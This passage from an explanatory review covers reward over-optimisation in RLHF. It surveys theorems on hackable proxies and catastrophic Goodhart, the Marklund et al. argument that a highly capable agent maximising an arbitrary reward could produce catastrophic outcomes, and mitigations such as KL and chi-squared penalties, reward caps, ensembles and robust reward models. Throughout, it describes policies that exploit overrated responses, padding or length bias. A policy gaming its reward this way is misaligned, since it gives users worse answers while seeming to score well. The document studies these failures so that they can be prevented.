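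A short calculation shows how both results can be true. If the average error is ε and every response makes up at least a fraction *m* of the data, no single error can exceed ε/*m*. The highest-scoring response can then be at most 2ε/*m* worse than the best one, since the reward model may overrate the first and underrate the second. With ten possible responses, each making up a tenth of the data, an average error of 0.01 limits this gap to 0.2. But if a terrible response makes up only 1% of the data, the reward model can overrate it by 1 point with the same average error.

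Language models are much closer to the second case. Any reply of a few hundred words has such a tiny probability that 2ε/*m* is too large to be a useful limit, so the guarantee against a decline requires far more accuracy than anyone could check. These results show that a decline can occur despite an excellent test score, but they do not show that training will find the overrated responses.

### Leaving something out of the reward

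A reward can also leave out something that people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which people value several attributes, the reward covers only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs.

Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. If those two start at 1 each and the others at 7 each (invented starting values), optimisation has this effect:

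| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the trade is good, because the rewarded attributes gain 4 points each while the others lose 2. Later, the rewarded attributes gain only about 2 more points each while the others lose 5.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising a fixed, incomplete reward must eventually lower the true value if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which is true, for example, if each attribute brings diminishing returns. Second, at least one attribute that the reward omits must be able to fall very low. If that attribute can fall far enough, the true value drops below any given level. The result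 applies to every optimiser that pushes the reward as high as it can go.

Language-model training has some of these features. If annotators never check whether citations are real, the reward model's scores may not depend on it, and a response of limited length has to trade some qualities against others. But developers stop training well before the proxy reaches its maximum, and there is a limit to how bad a single reply can be. Training can also improve several qualities at once, because the starting model is usually far from the best achievable. The theorem therefore offers a plausible cause of over-optimisation but doesn't prove that it must happen in RLHF.

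### Almost any proxy can be hacked

An imperfect reward model could perhaps still be safe to optimise. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy *unhackable* if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. A proxy is *hackable* if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Ties don't count, so an unhackable proxy may rate two policies equally even when their true rewards differ.

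"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because no choice of rooms earns more from this proxy while being worth less to the owner.

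That protection disappears if the robot can act at random. Compare these two policies under the second proxy:

| Policy | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the attic only | 1 | 1 |
| Always clean the kitchen, and clean the attic 90% of the time | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The proxy favours the first policy, although the second is worth nearly twice as much to the owner.

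Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the set of possible policies includes all small random variations on some policy, then an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same value. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, so policies of equal value lie on parallel planes. Unless the planes for the proxy and the true reward line up, they cross, and a small change in policy can raise one reward while lowering the other. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't help, since that set still contains small variations in every direction.

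There is more hope if the set of policies is finite, because an imperfect but useful proxy can be unhackable on such a set. Skalse and colleagues' second theorem, with its conditions corrected in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), guarantees that at least one such proxy exists unless the policies' action frequencies all lie on a single line. This exception covers the case of only two policies of different value, where any proxy that distinguishes them either agrees completely with the true reward or reverses it. But even where such a proxy exists, nothing suggests that a reward model trained on human comparisons would be one.

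Language models sample their words from probabilities that training can change by small amounts, so they fit the first theorem well. It implies that practically every reward model is hackable, in the sense that it ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. The theorem doesn't establish whether training would move from the better policy to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. It would count a dishwashing robot's reward as hackable because the robot would score poorly if it solved climate change instead of washing dishes, even though nobody expects it to learn to do that during training.

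### Why quality rises before it falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain how training can reach such a pair. They study Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and receives a reward for each choice. They represent a policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies form a solid shape with flat sides, and training moves the point in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

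While the point is inside the shape, it can move straight in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. This also raises the true reward if that direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that raises the true reward fastest. When the point reaches a side, it has to slide along it, and this new direction may lower the true reward.

A small example shows the change of direction. A policy can give three kinds of answer:

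| | Good answer | Fair answer | Useless answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | |
| Proxy reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| Share at the start | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.74 |
| Share when useless answers run out | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0.82 |
| Share at the end | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.70 |

The most direct way to increase the share of fair answers is to reduce the shares of good and useless answers equally. At first, each 10-percentage-point increase replaces 5 points of good answers and 5 of useless ones, which raises average quality by 0.02. Once no useless answers remain, each further 10-point increase replaces only good answers and lowers average quality by 0.03.

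In experiments on small simulated worlds, such as grids and randomly generated environments, Karwowski and colleagues found that true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. They created proxies by mixing the true reward with another random one, so this figure depends on how they drew the rewards and is weak evidence of how often the same happens with language models. True reward was less likely to fall when the proxy and the true reward pointed in similar directions.

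They also prove that a developer who knows an upper limit θ on the angle between the two rewards can avoid the decline by stopping early. Training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its maximum possible value. For an angle of 30 degrees, the threshold is half the maximum. In the example, the angle is about 77 degrees, so the threshold is 97% of the maximum. The gain drops to 87% when the useless answers run out, so the rule stops training at the peak.

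The rule prevented a decline in every experiment, but it often stopped optimisation too early. The average loss of reward ranged from 10% to 44%, depending on the environment. The rule has to stop before any true reward within the permitted angle could decline, even though most of them would have kept improving.

This theory shows that a decline can occur in language models and describes a way to rule it out in principle. The geometry also applies to text, where the state is the prompt and the words so far. But nobody can list the frequency of every possible word in every possible context, and developers have no reliable limit on the angle. If they assume too small an angle, the guarantee no longer holds.

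### Rare responses with enormous rewards

A KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can fail completely if extreme rewards are not rare enough. Whether it can fail this way depends on how quickly the chance of a reward above *t* shrinks as *t* grows. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if this chance eventually shrinks more slowly than every exponential *e*^−*ct* with *c* > 0, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

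Consider the responses with rewards above some very high threshold *t*, and suppose the reference policy writes one of them with probability *p* = 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion. A new policy raises this probability to *a* = 0.001 and otherwise behaves as before. The KL divergence is

$$a\log\frac{a}{p}+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-p}$$

The first term is 0.001 × ln(10⁹), or about 0.021, and the second is about −0.001, so the move costs about 0.02 nats. How much proxy reward it brings depends on the tail:

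| Chance of a reward above *t* | Threshold for a one-in-a-trillion chance | Average reward above the threshold | Rise in average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/*t*² (heavy tail) | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | About 2,000 |
| *e*^−*t* (light tail) | 27.6 | 28.6 | About 0.03 |

In both cases, 99.9% of the policy's responses are the same as before. If true quality runs from 0 to 1, its average can therefore change by at most 0.001, even though the heavy-tailed reward rises by about 2,000.

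With a threshold of a billion, the heavy-tailed policy can gain the same 2,000 points by moving only a millionth of its probability, which reduces the KL divergence to about 0.00003 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that under any heavy-tailed reward, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If true quality has a light tail, these policies are barely better than the reference, an outcome Kwa and colleagues call *catastrophic Goodhart*.

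If the reward is light-tailed, limiting the KL divergence also limits the gain in reward, and the maximum gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does. For example, under Aouad and colleagues' bound for a normally distributed reward, the gain is at most 0.2 standard deviations when the divergence is 0.02 nats.

The heavy-tail theorem shows that a useless policy with a very high score can exist, but not that training will produce it. Training might fail to find such a policy because it would almost never sample the example's one-in-a-trillion response unless gradual changes led to it. Language models with a length limit also have finitely many possible responses, so their rewards can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The theorem's practical relevance depends on whether rewards look heavy-tailed over the range that training could reach.

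### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models: Starling, with 7 billion parameters, and a smaller one with 1.4 billion. Starling's scores on 16,000 passages generated by a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve, as did the smaller model's scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but no sensible reference policy would produce such text.

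Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so the researchers also searched for strings that Starling would score highly, using a method designed for attacking language models. The best string they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the Llama model. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from the reference policy and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. That gain is far too small for so much divergence, so this string at least could not cause catastrophic Goodhart.

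These tests suggest light tails but aren't conclusive. They cover two reward models that are small by current standards, and the search examined only a tiny fraction of the possible strings. They also measured the tail of the score, not of the error. Kwa and colleagues think a light-tailed score is unlikely to contain a heavy-tailed error, since quality would have to cancel the error out.

### When errors depend on quality

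Light tails alone are not enough to prevent a decline. For a guarantee that strong optimisation raises true quality, Kwa and colleagues also assume that the error is independent of quality. The exact solution to the training objective shows why this assumption is so powerful. It multiplies each response's probability by

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{q+e}{\beta}\right)=\exp\!\left(\frac{q}{\beta}\right)\times\exp\!\left(\frac{e}{\beta}\right)$$

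If errors are independent of quality, the second factor, exp(*e*/β), has the same average at every level of quality, so it cancels out when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. For a given β, the policy's average quality is then the same as it would be with a perfect reward. The errors increase the KL divergence but do no other harm. This argument works only if the average of the second factor is finite, and it is infinite for every β when the errors have a heavy upper tail.

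Independent errors can make quality decline if they have heavy tails and the developer keeps only responses above a threshold. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a proxy equal to the goal plus an error. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest proxy values. Kwa and colleagues prove that with independent, heavy-tailed errors, average quality returns to the reference policy's level as the threshold rises. Average quality can't fall below that level, because a better response is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one.

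Real errors are unlikely to be independent of quality. A reward model that overrates padding, for example, makes its largest errors on padded answers, which are worse because of the padding. Errors that average zero at every level of quality can still cause over-optimisation, as this simplified version of an example from Kwa and colleagues shows. Half of the reference policy's responses are good (quality 1), and the reward model scores them correctly. The other half are bad (quality 0), and the reward model scores 80% of these correctly, overrates 10% by two points and underrates 10% by two points. The highest scores therefore all go to bad responses. Average quality rises from 0.50 to 0.64 when the KL penalty coefficient β is 1, but falls to 0.54 when β is 0.5 and 0.15 when it is 0.25.

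Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence between error and quality explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall even though reward models appear to have light tails. They suggest that responses with large errors may have features that people dislike, but they did not test this. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the public ones. The first explanation seems more likely, since such dependence is enough to produce a decline and is easy to find in real reward models.

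### How much would a safe objective have to specify?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a much more capable agent that finds the best possible way to maximise its reward. In their model, the reward depends only on outcomes, and nearly all of the enormous number of possible outcomes are far worse than the present situation. The wrong goal is dangerous because the agent is competent. An untrained robot would fall over and lie there, while a superintelligent robot maximising an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

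They calculate how much information about people's preferences the reward must contain for the average result to stay above a safety threshold. The minimum number of bits is

$$\frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{b}+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-b}\right]$$

Here *v* is the safety threshold, and *b* is close to the average value that results from maximising an arbitrary reward, but also includes half a standard deviation. *p* is the greatest chance that any given outcome is achievable, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The part in brackets roughly measures how hard it is to identify a safe outcome. The factor 1/*p* is there because that outcome may be impossible, so the reward must also identify about 1/*p* alternatives.

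If *v* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.001, the part in brackets is about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the reward needs at least 4 billion bits. A choice between two responses supplies at most one bit, so comparisons alone would take about 4 billion choices, a hundred times as many as Skywork AI collected from public datasets. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent needing far more, with millions or billions of outcomes that each take terabytes to specify.

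Under these assumptions, the average result must be catastrophic unless the reward contains enough information. But the basic theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, whereas reward models rely on thousands of comparisons to score responses that nobody has compared. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same value, and argue that the reward could still need just as much information. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

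They say their results cover the objectives that companies now produce, including those learned by RLHF. The theorem applies only loosely to chatbots. A reward model draws on its pretraining as well as on comparisons for information about what people value. It usually scores the text of a response, not everything that happens afterwards, and no training run fully maximises the reward. The theorem is more relevant to agents that developers reward for results over long tasks, and it would become more relevant as those agents got better at finding unexpected ways to succeed.

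Even in this setting, some optimisation is useful. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy that an agent can optimise gently to improve on its starting point. This requires only that some of the equally promising starting policies sometimes turn out better than others. The result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, does not give a way to calculate how much optimisation is safe and useful for a real system.

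## Do penalties, ensembles and more robust reward models prevent it?

Developers who can't collect more preference data can still limit how far the policy moves, combine several reward models, or train the reward model differently. None of these reliably prevents over-optimisation. Some only postpone the decline in the policy's quality, which makes long training less harmful but gives no better policy than stopping at the right moment. Others raise the peak quality, so developers get a better policy from the same preference data. Many experiments report the policy's quality only at the end of training, which makes these two benefits hard to tell apart.

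### Setting the KL penalty

The KL penalty is still the usual safeguard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that training code adds the reward model's score at the end of the response but applies the penalty to every token. The penalty for each token is about β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. If training has doubled a token's probability and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.07 points. A token that has become less likely adds slightly to the reward.

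Training without the KL penalty can leave a policy much worse than it started. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used a large reward model to define true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The starting policy had a true reward of 16.4. Training with no penalty reduced this to 9.2, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.8. The unpenalised policy might have done as well as the penalised one if training had stopped sooner, since Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acts much like early stopping.

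A penalty can also fail to stop the decline. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy to summarise Reddit posts. With a β of 0.01, true quality, as measured by a gold reward model, peaked at about 100 nats and then fell. With a β of 0.001, quality collapsed.

*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) presents a way to adjust the strength of the penalty without retraining, so that people or automated evaluators can try different strengths and choose the best one. The method follows from the exact solution to the training objective. In the earlier example with three responses, the policy trained at β = 0.1 had an expected quality of 0.67. Taking the square root of each ratio of new to old probability, then rescaling, gives the policy for β = 0.2, which has an expected quality of 0.77.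 A real language model has to do this one token at a time, so the result is only approximate.

Another option is to set a target score. Moskovitz and colleagues proposed this in 2023 for rewards with several components, and *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts it to a single reward model. The researchers first train policies with no KL penalty and find the proxy reward at which the gold reward peaks. They then train a new policy to reach that score while staying as close as possible to the reference policy. The algorithm puts more weight on the reward while the score is below the target and less once it is above.

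With one reward model, this method finds the peak but can't raise it. Among all policies with a given expected proxy reward, the one closest to the reference policy is the optimal policy for some value of β. In the three-response example, a target of 0.67 gives the same policy as a β of 0.25, with the same quality of 0.77. Separate targets for several components could raise the peak, because a policy that has reached its target for politeness, for example, gains nothing from extra politeness and has to improve in some other way. But setting the targets still requires measuring true quality.

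### Why a chi-squared penalty punishes rare responses more

The chi-squared divergence is an alternative to the KL divergence. It averages the ratio of new to old probabilities without taking the logarithm first:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]-1$$

KL and chi-squared penalties differ most for responses that the reference policy almost never gives. Suppose one policy doubles the probability of a common response from 10% to 20%, and another raises a one-in-a-million response to 1%. The KL divergence is 0.044 nats for the first policy and 0.082 nats for the second, so the second policy's penalty is less than twice as large. The chi-squared divergence is 0.11 for the first and 100 for the second, so the second policy's penalty is 900 times as large.

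The optimal policy under a chi-squared penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by

$$1+\frac{r(x,y)-\bar r}{2\beta}$$

where *r̄* is the reference policy's average reward. If any multiplier would be negative, that response's probability becomes zero and the constant changes so that the probabilities still add up to one. The multiplier rises in a straight line with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially.

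This matters in the three-response example, where A is good, B is mediocre, and C is a rare, poor response that the reward model overrates:

| Chi-squared penalty (β) | Probability of A | of B | of C | Expected proxy reward | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.054 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
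| 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 0.005 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

True quality now peaks at 0.85 instead of 0.77 with the same faulty reward model, but it still falls when the penalty is too weak. The higher peak depends on C being rare in the reference policy's responses. If an exploit is already common there, as padding often is, its probability ratio stays small and the chi-squared penalty has less of an advantage.

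Laidlaw and colleagues prove that limiting the chi-squared divergence can guarantee an improvement. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and let *G* be the gain in proxy reward, measured in standard deviations of that reward. The gain in true reward, measured in its own standard deviations, is then at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho}\left(G-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

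In the example, ρ is 0.67. At the peak, *G* is 1.05 and the divergence is 1.11, so the formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.41 standard deviations, or about 0.06 points of quality. The actual gain is 0.11 points.

For language models, the guarantee is usually too weak to be useful. The chi-squared divergence is always at least exp(KL divergence) − 1, so a policy with a KL divergence of 10 nats from its reference has a chi-squared divergence of at least 22,000. With the same correlation, the formula would guarantee an improvement only if the proxy reward had risen by more than about 110 standard deviations.

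In practice, the chi-squared penalty has had only a small advantage over KL. In the RLHF experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, the best chi-squared penalty produced a true reward of 16.94, compared with 16.81 for the best KL penalty. Repeated runs varied by 0.07 with chi-squared and 0.27 with KL, so chi-squared gave more consistent results but not clearly higher rewards. The researchers chose each penalty's strength by looking at the true reward, which developers normally can't do.

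Their other experiments suggest that agents working over many steps need a different kind of limit. In one simulation, an agent gave insulin to patients with diabetes, and its proxy reward overweighted the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less at each step hardly changed the agent's individual actions but eventually moved patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Whichever divergence the researchers used, penalising changes in the actions did not improve on the starting policy, but penalising changes in how often the agent reached each combination of glucose level and action brought most of the possible improvement. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two kinds of limit are the same.

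*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) added a chi-squared penalty to DPO, which needs no separate reward model. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline's. After one pass through the data, the new method won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO won 55.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. After four passes, the figures were 48.0% and 38.0%. With a penalty one-tenth as strong, the new method stayed above 50% as the number of passes increased, while DPO fell from 14.7% to 0.5%. The chi-squared penalty therefore made training much less sensitive to bad settings, but the best results were about the same.

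### Capping the score

Developers can also cap the reward. If they cap all scores at 0.7 in the three-response example, the overrated response C ties with A, so training can't make C more common relative to A. B gradually disappears, and true quality rises towards 0.88 without a later decline, however small β becomes.

Choosing the cap is difficult. A cap of 0.5 would give all three responses the same score, so the policy would learn nothing. With a cap of 0.9, C would still have the highest score. A cap also can't correct an exploit whose score is within the normal range. But it rules out the catastrophic outcome that Kwa and colleagues derived from heavy-tailed errors, because moving a thousandth of the policy's probability to other responses can then raise the average reward by at most a thousandth of the reward's range.

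A gentler option is to pass the score through the sigmoid function. Raising a score from 0 to 2 then increases the reward from 0.50 to 0.88, while raising it from 4 to 6 adds less than 0.02. Because reward scores have no fixed zero, developers should first subtract the score of a reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the sigmoid of the difference is the predicted chance that an annotator would prefer the new response to the reference. The policy therefore gains little reward by improving a response that annotators would already almost always prefer.

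### When several reward models disagree

A single reward model's score does not show how reliable it is. Several models trained separately might score an unfamiliar response differently, so developers can treat disagreement as a warning. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this idea with a gold reward, comparing three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

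Suppose three reward models give an ordinary response scores of 0.70, 0.68 and 0.72, and give a response that exploits a flaw in one of them scores of 1.4, 0.2 and 0.5.

| | Ordinary response | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Minimum | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Mean minus variance | 0.70 | 0.31 |

The mean can't separate the two responses, but both of the more cautious rules reject the exploit.

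Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules approximate one formula:

$$\text{combined score}=-\beta\,\log\frac{e^{-r_1/\beta}+e^{-r_2/\beta}+\dots+e^{-r_K/\beta}}{K}$$

Here *K* is the number of reward models and *r*ᵢ is the score from model *i*. When β is very large, the result is close to the mean score. As β approaches zero, the lowest score dominates the sum, and the result approaches that score. If the possible scores follow a bell curve, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same β as in the KL penalty, so that developers have one fewer setting to choose.

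This can make the variance rule too harsh. With a β of 0.1, the exploit's score would be 0.70 − 0.39/0.2 = −1.25, far below the score any of the three models gave it. The full formula gives about 0.3. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few models. Its typical error is 71% with five models and 100% with three. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how much the choice of rule matters in training.

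A more serious problem is that the reward models can all make the same error. Suppose all three add 0.2 points for padding. A padded version of the ordinary response then scores 0.90, 0.88 and 0.92. Its minimum is higher than before and its variance is unchanged, so the cautious rules reward padding as much as a single model would. Ensemble members often start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same comparisons, so they are likely to share errors. Ono and colleagues note that in experiments Eisenstein and colleagues first reported in 2023, policies trained on ensembles still exploited irrelevant features when all the members rewarded them.

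Running several reward models also takes more compute. A 2024 method called WARM instead averages their parameters into one network. This can weaken quirks that only one model learned, but Hahami and colleagues point out that it discards the information about disagreement. If the three reward models in the example differed only in their last layer, the averaged model would score the exploit at exactly 0.70, the same as the ordinary response. Weight averaging also can't remove a preference for padding that all the models share.

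### A direct comparison

Ono and colleagues compared an ensemble with several other methods, including their new one, SignCert-PO. SignCert-PO uses a single reward model and estimates how easily a small change in that model could reverse each training update.

In GRPO, the sign of a response's advantage decides whether training makes it more or less likely. If a response has advantage *A* and the reward model's internal numbers for it are at distance *D* from the group's average, then the smallest change in the last layer's weights that could reverse that sign has length

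$$\Delta=\frac{|A|}{D}$$

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error the developer wants to guard against. Suppose two responses have an advantage of 0.5, but one is at distance 1 from the average and the other at distance 10. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the first response keeps 80% of its advantage. The multiplier for the second is −1, so training makes that response less likely even though the reward model scored it above average.

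The researchers tested the methods on Reddit summaries and general instructions. The table shows how often a gold reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the policy's answers to human-written ones. The ensemble had three members and used the mean of their scores minus a multiple of the variance.

| Policy and task | Before training | Ordinary training | Ensemble | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
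| Pythia 1B, summaries | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, summaries | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instructions | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, instructions | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

On summaries, the ensemble did worse than ordinary training every time. On instructions, ordinary training left both policies worse than they started. The ensemble prevented most or all of that damage but brought no clear improvement. The comparison somewhat disadvantages ensembles because the researchers gave them smaller reward models to keep the total size similar. Larger ones didn't help in the one case they tried, the smallest policy's summaries. Four of the six ensemble results come from a single training run.

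SignCert-PO raised the peak in at least one case. For the smallest policy's summaries, its final gold reward was higher than the best that ordinary training reached at any point, so even perfect early stopping of ordinary training would not have matched it. The benefit was much smaller for summaries by the Qwen policies, and it shrank for the smallest policy when the reward model had more data. SignCert-PO also needed a KL penalty, since quality collapsed with both methods when β was 0.001. The researchers used the gold standard to choose every method's settings, and a developer would need new human judgements to do the same.

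Another competitor, the behaviour-supported method from the 2025 paper that adapted Moskovitz's constraint, performed very differently at two policy sizes. It produced the best summaries of any method with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, winning 78.3% of comparisons. With the 3-billion-parameter version it won only 63.1%, compared with 89.9% for ordinary training.

### Training a more robust reward model

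The remaining approach is to change what the reward model learns from the same comparisons. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) traces poor performance on unfamiliar text to the size of the model's internal numbers, which varies too much from one response to another and can produce extreme scores. This happens because the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between two scores widens, and a network can widen the gap by making those numbers larger.

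Their remedy adds a penalty when the scores in a training batch don't sum to zero. If most scores are near zero and one is 40, the sum is far from zero, so training pulls the outlier back. In reward models with 8 billion parameters, this improved accuracy on difficult comparisons by more than 5%. A policy trained on the new reward model wrote answers that were 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges the answers. The shorter answers suggest that the policy relied less on length to raise its score.

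*BaseReward* (2025), which describes a reward model for text and images, tested a similar penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards zero. It also tested adjusting scores for length, but left both methods out of its standard recipe.

Developers can also train a reward model to give similar scores to paraphrases. *reWordBench* (2025) tested whether reward models change their judgements when the wording or format of the input changes, and found that this training made them more robust, even to changes quite unlike paraphrasing. A language-model judge also preferred the answers that a reward model trained this way helped to produce. The benefit did not extend to safety questions, probably because the training data contained none.

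Information-bottleneck methods try to remove irrelevant details from the reward model's internal numbers by training them to retain as little information about the text as possible while still predicting people's choices. InfoRM (2024) is the best-known example. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) object in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* that this doesn't guarantee the removal of any particular bias. If annotators tend to choose longer answers, length helps to predict their choices, so training favours keeping it. Their own method penalises the reward model when a second network can predict a chosen feature, such as length, from its internal numbers. But developers have to name the bias in advance, as with the single-bias corrections described earlier.

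Duan and colleagues designed their Bayesian reward model to remove biases that nobody has identified. It represents each response as a list of features, multiplies each feature by a weight, and adds the results to get a score. Neither features nor weights can be negative. Training pushes most of them towards zero, so that a few features determine each score and those that don't reliably predict people's choices drop out. The model treats features and weights as uncertain, so it can also estimate how uncertain a score is.

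They compared it with other methods on RewardBench, using two small language models and either 40,000 or 400,000 comparisons:

| Average accuracy | Gemma, 40,000 | Gemma, 400,000 | Gemma 2, 40,000 | Gemma 2, 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 64.5% | 68.2% | 75.7% | 77.5% |
| Ensemble | 65.2% | 67.0% | 77.8% | 78.2% |
| InfoRM | 71.2% | 72.7% | 79.2% | 80.7% |
| Bayesian model | 72.5% | 73.2% | 79.7% | 79.5% |

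Both newer designs beat the ensemble in every column, and the differences between them are small. On a set of RM-Bench pairs in which the worse answer was longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 with an ordinary reward model to 0.12 with the Bayesian one. Accuracy across all of RM-Bench rose by only 3.1 points, nearly all of it from safety questions.

The results after reinforcement learning are less convincing. Duan and colleagues used PPO to train two 8-billion-parameter policies and tested each on eight standard benchmarks. They report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points, but their averages for the starting models don't match the individual scores in the same table. Recalculating from those scores gives gains of 7.5 and 0.2 points. Most of the 7.5-point gain came from two benchmarks, one for trivia and one for reading comprehension. For the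 second policy, four of the five other reward methods had higher averages than the Bayesian model.

Their best-of-n test measures over-optimisation more directly. As selection became stronger, the ordinary reward model began to choose worse answers by the gold standard, while the Bayesian model's choices continued to agree with it. Two human experts also judged 50 pairs of answers, and preferred those of the first PPO-trained policy to the starting model's 51% of the time, with 18% ties. This comparison doesn't show whether a policy trained on an ordinary reward model would have done as well.

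## Does collecting new feedback during training help?

New comparisons usually help because they cover the responses that the policy has started to produce. In the earlier example with three responses, the overrated response C makes up 2% of the reference policy's output, so only about 4% of random pairs compare it with a better answer. After training with β = 0.1 raises C's share to 42%, almost half of all pairs do. Annotators would mostly reject C in those pairs, and a reward model retrained on their choices would score it lower.

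Rare exploits make it impractical to collect enough comparisons before training. An exploit that the reference policy writes once in a million responses would appear in about one of every 500,000 pairs. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) makes the more general point that the range of responses in a fixed dataset limits what a policy can learn from it, so efficient training needs new data from the current policy.

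### Weekly retraining at Anthropic

Anthropic collected new feedback during training in 2022, as *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes. For about five weeks, annotators chatted with the company's latest policies and chose between their responses. Roughly once a week, Anthropic added these choices to its existing data and trained a new reward model and a new policy. This produced 22,000 comparisons, in addition to 96,000 helpfulness comparisons from earlier models. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so Anthropic gave annotators several policies at once, saved at different points in training.

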